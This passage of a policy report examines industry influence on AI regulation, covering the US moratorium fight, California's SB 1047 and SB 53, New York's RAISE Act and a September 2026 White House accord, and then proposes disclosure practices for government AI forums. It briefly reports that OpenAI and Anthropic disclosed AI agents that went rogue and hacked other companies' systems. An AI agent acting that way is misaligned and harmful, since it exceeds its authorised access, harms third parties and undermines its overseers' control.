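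In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money. Republican governors and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

K-12 Dive, an education news site, reports that opponents had argued the moratorium would threaten children's safety online, and that the day before the vote the White House had announced a pledge by 67 technology companies and associations to support AI education. Any goodwill from the pledge didn't win the moratorium more than one vote in the Senate. Industry wasn't united, either, as Dario Amodei of Anthropic had publicly called the moratorium too blunt. The Senate's vote went against what most companies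 had asked for, so something other than their influence better explains it.

Supporters of the moratorium tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States on the list could lose some broadband funding. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. The order also promised a proposal for a federal law that would leave alone state rules on child safety, a concern that had helped defeat the moratorium.

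The December order is consistent with industry influence, because companies had asked for federal protection for most of a year and got a weaker version from the White House. Trump had also argued for a single standard in July, and Sacks, whose own views were clear, helped lead the effort. Comparing earlier drafts of the order with the companies' letters could show whether anyone outside government supplied the wording.

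### California's two bills

In August 2024, California's lawmakers passed SB 1047, a bill on advanced AI that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed a narrower bill, SB 53.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it, and be able to shut the model down | Publish one and follow it |
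| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate advanced models, although it later asked for the federal approach to stay voluntary. Anthropic neither backed nor opposed the bill at first, and in July 2024 it sent lawmakers a list of proposed changes. It objected to a new state agency for advanced models and to the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. In mid-August lawmakers removed both. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, said publicly that lawmakers had accepted a number of Anthropic's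 amendments.

Those two changes meet the standard for documented influence. Anthropic's request is dated, the text then changed in the direction Anthropic asked, and the bill's author gave the request as a reason. Other companies had objected to the same clauses, so Anthropic may share the credit, but the influence still came from industry. No forum was involved, and the message wasn't optimistic. Anthropic accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe but disagreed about when the state should step in.

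The veto is harder to assess, though it is consistent with industry influence. On 17 September, twelve days before it, Newsom told an audience at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce, that the bill could have a "chilling effect" on open-source developers, which was industry's argument. In his veto message, however, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and few companies had asked for a wider law. Several Democratic members of Congress had also urged him to reject the bill.

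Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice, and the panel's June 2025 report emphasised transparency. SB 53 follows that approach, which suited companies better than liability did. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or had agreed to safety testing with the federal government. In September 2025, lawmakers deleted a provision for outside audits from a draft of SB 53, shortly before Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the deletion is consistent with company influence.

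The law as a whole still added duties where California had none, so it tightened the rules. The panel's report and Wiener's persistence explain that better than anything the companies wanted.

### Election money and the New York primary

Companies that lost in the Senate could try to influence who was elected to it. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who wanted a light national framework. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Meta set up its own committees for state races. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which favours safety rules. A total for AI-related spending on the 2026 elections would therefore combine money from opposing campaigns, as federal lobbying totals do.

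Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, as its first target. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and he was running for Congress in Manhattan. The group spent heavily against him before the Democratic primary of June 2026, but the spending reportedly did not achieve its aim. In his campaign, Bores had presented the attacks as proof that the industry feared him.

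The act was already law before the primary and remained law afterward, so the primary is rated "better explained otherwise". A costly failure may still frighten lawmakers elsewhere, since someone considering a similar bill in a poorer district may notice the amount spent more than the result. Evidence of that effect would lie in bills that legislators never introduced, which leave few records.

The act had become milder before the primary. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments, and the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Technology companies had lobbied against the bill, so the reduction is consistent with industry influence. Hochul's stated aim of matching California's law, whose maximum is also $1 million, explains the new figure about as well.

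### The accord of 29 September 2026

By the spring of 2026, the federal government was examining new models again. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These reviews are voluntary. Then OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems.

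On 14 September, some of the industry's most prominent leaders called for greater government oversight, and Trump pushed back, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). He said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported.

Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, combines Semafor and Politico reports on its origin. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang gathered support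 among the guests for a White House lunch. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported the story first. Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

The lunch was private, like Schumer's first forum, but this one ended with a signed document. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but their companies did not sign.

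The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether the controls work, and give the auditor's reports to a board committee. They also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Some companies were already taking some of these steps. A later law remains possible, as the text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps".

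Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it set no penalties and no dates. On the six-component scale it scored 1 out of 12 in September, for covering some of the leading developers. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
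- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

That raises the deadlines score to 1 and the total to 2. The commitment sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet it by hiring an auditor on December 31, before any audit has begun.

Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the task force, thinks this arrangement is stronger than it seems. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Kupor and other officials believe audits and direct reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. A company that told investors its controls worked after an auditor had told the board otherwise would have a legal problem. If Kupor is right, the accord deserves a 1 for penalties as well. But this pressure works best on companies with public shareholders, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns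 day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had just postponed its share listing.

SB 1047 and an early draft of SB 53 both included outside audits, but California ended up not requiring them. A year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower law, six companies promised to undergo outside audits. They choose their own auditors, and the state has no right to see the results.

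### Why the White House moved

The promise about hacking is the best evidence of what changed. It addresses the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, and would otherwise be an odd inclusion in a one-page accord. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Testing had begun in May, so government concern about the technology was already growing before the September lunch.

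Voters were worried too. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, cited by The Straits Times, found that 73% of respondents thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and communities across the country were fighting new data centres. At the same driveway press conference, Trump promised that the companies would contribute to those communities.

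Officials disagreed about oversight. According to Curi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Sacks and Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, worried that new rules could slow development or reduce competition. A voluntary accord partly satisfied both camps. Sacks treated it as settling the matter, while Amodei called it only "a start".

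New evidence of danger, together with the election, therefore explains the move towards more oversight better than industry optimism does. The accord's voluntary status and its list of controls and audits need separate grades. Trump had ruled out regulation before his dinner with Zuckerberg, so his own position better explains why the accord is voluntary. The list is consistent with influence and nearly documented. Several people close to the meeting named Zuckerberg as its chief architect, but they spoke anonymously, and there is no earlier government draft for comparison. Confirmation of their account by one official on the record, or a copy of the draft that Zuckerberg sent round, would probably be enough to raise the grade.

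Money could have influenced the president's position earlier. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, and Google, SpaceX and Meta sponsored the launch of a government chatbot on the day of the accord. Donors get a hearing more easily than critics. But some of the same companies' leaders asked for oversight that September, and Trump refused.

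His later statements on regulation were mixed. In an interview after the midterms, he said he didn't mind guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". These statements are compatible if guardrails are something companies build for themselves. On the day of the accord he had promised never to "stifle" the technology, and Kupor has argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

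Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It has 120 days to do its work, and Kupor has said it may recommend dividing AI regulation among existing agencies. Its recommendations should arrive in early 2027, about when the companies' first board reviews are due, and can be compared with the accord's sentence about turning the steps into law.

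## Running forums and consultations with less risk of capture

An official planning the next AI forum can give companies fewer private chances to change a draft rule, and can keep a record detailed enough to show whether they changed it. Most of the available advice comes from fields other than AI.

The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) recommends four defences against capture: hearing from people with opposing interests, publishing information, holding decision-makers to account, and setting integrity rules inside public bodies. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying* (2024) applies more directly to forums, because its definition of an advisory group includes conferences, task forces and delegations to international forums, if outsiders take part and governments receive advice there. It recommends that governments disclose such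 groups' funders and their members' private interests and past jobs. Transparency International's *Statement on the revised Recommendation of the OECD council* welcomed the inclusion of delegations. The Recommendation is not binding, so its effect depends on governments choosing to follow it.

### The tobacco rule and its record

Tobacco control has something stronger. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which governments adopted in 2008, start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between that industry and public health. Under the guidelines, governments should:

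- meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible;
- refuse voluntary agreements with the industry, and any industry code that stands in for a law;
- refuse draft laws that the industry wrote or helped to write;
- keep industry employees off policy committees and treaty delegations;
- refuse payments, gifts and services.

Governments have mostly ignored this advice. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making*, compared 155 countries' laws and practices with 24 of the recommendations and found that countries had implemented 16% of them. Only eight countries had adopted more than half. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the team relied on governments' incomplete reports and received only 15 replies from the 104 governments it emailed.

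Existing rules often don't extend beyond the health ministry. Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues (2022), in *Norms, rules and policy tools*, interviewed 115 people in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, which rank among the better performers, and found that officials elsewhere in government often knew little about Article 5.3. A Ugandan trade official admitted the conflict of interest, "but you have to support the economy". A company that can't lobby the health ministry can try the trade ministry next, which political scientists call venue-shopping.

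Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing the World Health Organization*, studied 17 Indian states with their own versions of the rule and held focus groups with 258 officials and campaigners. Only six or seven states (the paper's text and table give different counts) had an active oversight committee. Letters worked better, and most partnerships ended after health officials wrote to the schools and municipal agencies that had taken tobacco money. But participants in two states reported that companies had switched to approaching junior officials, sometimes through front groups.

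Whether such rules lead to stricter tobacco policy is harder to establish. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared interference scores in 30 countries with the strength of their tobacco controls in *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures*. Each additional 10 points of interference, on a scale of 100, was associated with controls about 0.9 points weaker on a scale from 6 to 29. Of the index's seven parts, only governments' preventive measures had a clear link to stronger controls, and transparency had none.

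This finding should discourage an official who plans only to publish a guest list, but the evidence is thin. Testing seven parts of the index gives roughly a 30% chance that at least one will pass the usual statistical test by luck, and the preventive measures include procedures for disclosing contacts. Campaigners also compile the index, and a country that resists the industry for other reasons would score well on both scales.

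Protections can also disappear with a change of government. In the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025), New Zealand fell from 2nd to 53rd place in two years as a new government reversed its tobacco policies.

### How far the tobacco model carries over

Governments would lose more by refusing to talk to AI developers than a health ministry loses by refusing to talk to people who sell an addictive and lethal product. Officials depend on developers for knowledge of the newest models. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, but it also thinks AI could bring large economic gains.

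Defining the industry would also be difficult. One participant told Bhojani and colleagues that officials didn't know whether "the tobacco industry" meant manufacturers, wholesalers or shops. Banks, hospitals and car makers all build or use AI, so a ban on unnecessary contact with "AI companies" could cover much of the economy.

Food is a closer comparison for AI than tobacco is, because people need food and its makers' interests conflict with public health only some of the time. Ralston and colleagues describe the WHO's six-step procedure for managing conflicts of interest in nutrition policy, which gives officials more practical help than the tobacco guidelines do. But no treaty obliges governments to use it, and governments don't agree that the food industry and public health are in fundamental conflict. A version for AI would probably offer similar practical help and face the same limits.

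Still, several of the tobacco rules make sense for any industry. Officials can refuse gifts and keep company employees off the bodies that decide on rules. They can also refuse to accept a company's draft as a substitute for law. The White House accord of September 2026 would fail that test if, as reported, Zuckerberg drafted it. The tobacco rules' ban on all voluntary agreements would do harm in AI, because Britain's testing of models before release depends on such agreements. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries to call for separating public and private interests and for binding rules on contact between government and industry. For AI, the rules on contact are easier to defend than full separation.

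The tobacco guidelines advise governments that own tobacco companies to separate managing them from making tobacco policy. A similar separation for AI may matter more than any choice about a forum, because technology ministries often court AI investors and draft AI rules at the same time, as India's does. If the two jobs can't go to different ministries, they can at least go to different teams, with the rule-writing team running any session on draft rules.

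### Six choices, in order

The ministry should write the agenda, because whoever writes it decides which problems ministers hear about. It should publish the questions about a month ahead and take written suggestions from anyone. At least one session should ask whether a binding duty is needed. Officials may then pick the wrong technical questions, and some chief executives may stay away from a programme they can't shape. Fooks and colleagues expect written rules for meetings to limit companies' control of agendas, but they didn't measure the effect.

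A forum sponsor can gain goodwill without asking for anything, and the tobacco guidelines treat a gift as a conflict of interest even if nobody promises a favour in return. Government can pay for everything, but the event will be smaller. Selling exhibition stands at a published price is a reasonable compromise if buyers don't also get speaking slots or dinner with the minister. One Indian police department reported a rule against sponsorship from any private organisation. Such a rule also spares officials from deciding which sponsors count as industry.

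Companies employ people to attend forums, while a patients' group may not be able to afford the travel. The OECD wants officials to seek out under-represented views, which in practice means inviting people early and paying for their travel. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected to the New Delhi summit partly because of who had access. Guests funded by a ministry may hesitate to criticise it, so a research council or similar body should choose them. The evidence that balanced attendance helps is indirect, since Haeder and Yackee's finding about one-sided lobbying comes from White House reviews of specific rules, not from conferences.

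Public sessions let critics answer a claim while their answer can still affect the rules. Companies will say less in public, and some information, such as an unfixed security flaw, should stay private. The OECD accepts exemptions for confidential information, but organisers should publish their reason for closing a session and should not discuss draft rules in it. Fooks and colleagues think admitting civil society groups as observers could be the most effective way to reduce industry influence, though few countries do it. Observers could sign a confidentiality agreement that covers technical details but leaves them free to report any request to change a rule.

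The OECD recommends that governments publish a "footprint" of each public decision, recording who tried to influence it, what they submitted, and how officials included other people. Fooks and colleagues found that most countries that disclose meetings with the tobacco industry give only dates, names and broad topics, so outsiders have to request the minutes. Fuller records take staff time, and officials may write blander notes if they expect strangers to read them. But fuller records also let a ministry show that it resisted industry pressure, which many people doubt. In a 2023 OECD survey, 43% of people thought their government would probably accept a company's demand for a policy that helped its industry and harmed society.

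A minister who has just shared a stage with chief executives is badly placed to decide on a clause they dislike. Waiting several weeks gives people who weren't at the forum time to respond. The OECD's cooling-off periods apply to officials who change jobs, and nobody seems to have tested one for events. Companies sometimes want a delay, so the pause needs a fixed end date. Publishing the draft before the forum also helps, because people can then see any later changes.

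The consultation should stay open during the pause. If the ministry posts submissions as they arrive, charities and companies can answer each other's arguments and correct mistakes before the deadline. Everyone might wait until the last day to avoid a reply, but a short second round for replies only would reduce that risk.

### A one-page disclosure record

The record below is for an invented two-day forum in an invented country. The ministry publishes the record within a week and adds to it after deciding on the rule.

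| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | National AI Forum, 9–10 March 2027, hosted by the Ministry of Technology |
| Draft rule under discussion | AI Testing Bill, draft published 9 February; clause 7 requires an outside test before release |
| Agenda | Written by the ministry's rules team; published 9 February; 31 suggestions received, 6 adopted |
| Cost and funding | €600,000: ministry €540,000, state university €60,000 (venue); no company money |
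| Participants | 120: companies and trade associations 40, officials 30, universities 25, unions and charities 25 |
| Travel paid by the ministry | 18 people, chosen by the research council |
| Sessions | 11 public, with recordings online; 1 closed |
| Reason for closing | Unfixed security flaws in two models; two outside observers attended |
| Requests about the draft | Halden Models and the Digital Trades Federation: replace the outside test with self-testing. Patients' Alliance: publish the test results |
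| Side meetings | Minister and chief executive of Halden Models, 9 March, 20 minutes: data-centre site, then clause 7; note attached |
| Gifts and hospitality | Digital Trades Federation offered dinner to six officials; all declined |
| Investment announcements | Halden Models, €300 million data centre; ministry first told on 12 January |
| Next steps | Consultation closes 14 April; no change to the draft before 28 April |
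| After the decision | Each request listed as adopted, partly adopted or rejected, with the ministry's reason |

Officials will most want to leave out the rows on side meetings and investment. In this example, those rows show that the company discussed a €300 million project and clause 7 in the same conversation, and without them the forum would look balanced. They don't prove a bargain, but if clause 7 later becomes a self-test, a researcher will know which note to read.

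A lobbying register might name a company and its budget but would seldom identify the clause it lobbied on. A record of officials' conversations with companies still relies on the officials to report them honestly. The OECD recommends an independent oversight body that checks disclosures and can impose penalties. A national audit office could also check a sample of entries against ministers' diaries.

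### Expertise inside government

Disclosure doesn't help officials judge whether a technical claim is true. When a chief executive tells a forum that an outside test is impossible, someone in government needs to know enough to challenge the claim if it is wrong.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known attempt to build that knowledge. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting strong technical staff despite paying less than companies. Institutes in other countries use its testing software, Inspect.

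The AI Security Institute's advice gives ministers at least something to weigh against what they hear from industry on stage. The institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. In Byrne's (2026) transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister reads MPs a passage about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute studies AI's dangers, so it has its own reasons to stress them.

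The institute's weakness is access, which companies grant voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens. According to Parallel Parliament, an MP or peer asked in January 2026 whether the institute had seen the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, and Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on testing.

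An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access has a reason to be tactful about them. A legal right of access would remove some of that pressure, though a British law might not have settled a dispute with the White House. Access alone isn't enough. The business committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

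Governments that can't get early access can still test models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make a model work), because anyone can download and run those models. Many leading models are closed, though. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on how to verify and trace what AI agents do.

They also want the institute to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, which government estimates suggest could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The institute would then have an industry to promote as well as doing its technical work, the same double role that makes technology ministries awkward hosts. Its staff would be more useful at the next forum if they wrote the technical briefing and sat in the closed session without having an industry to promote.
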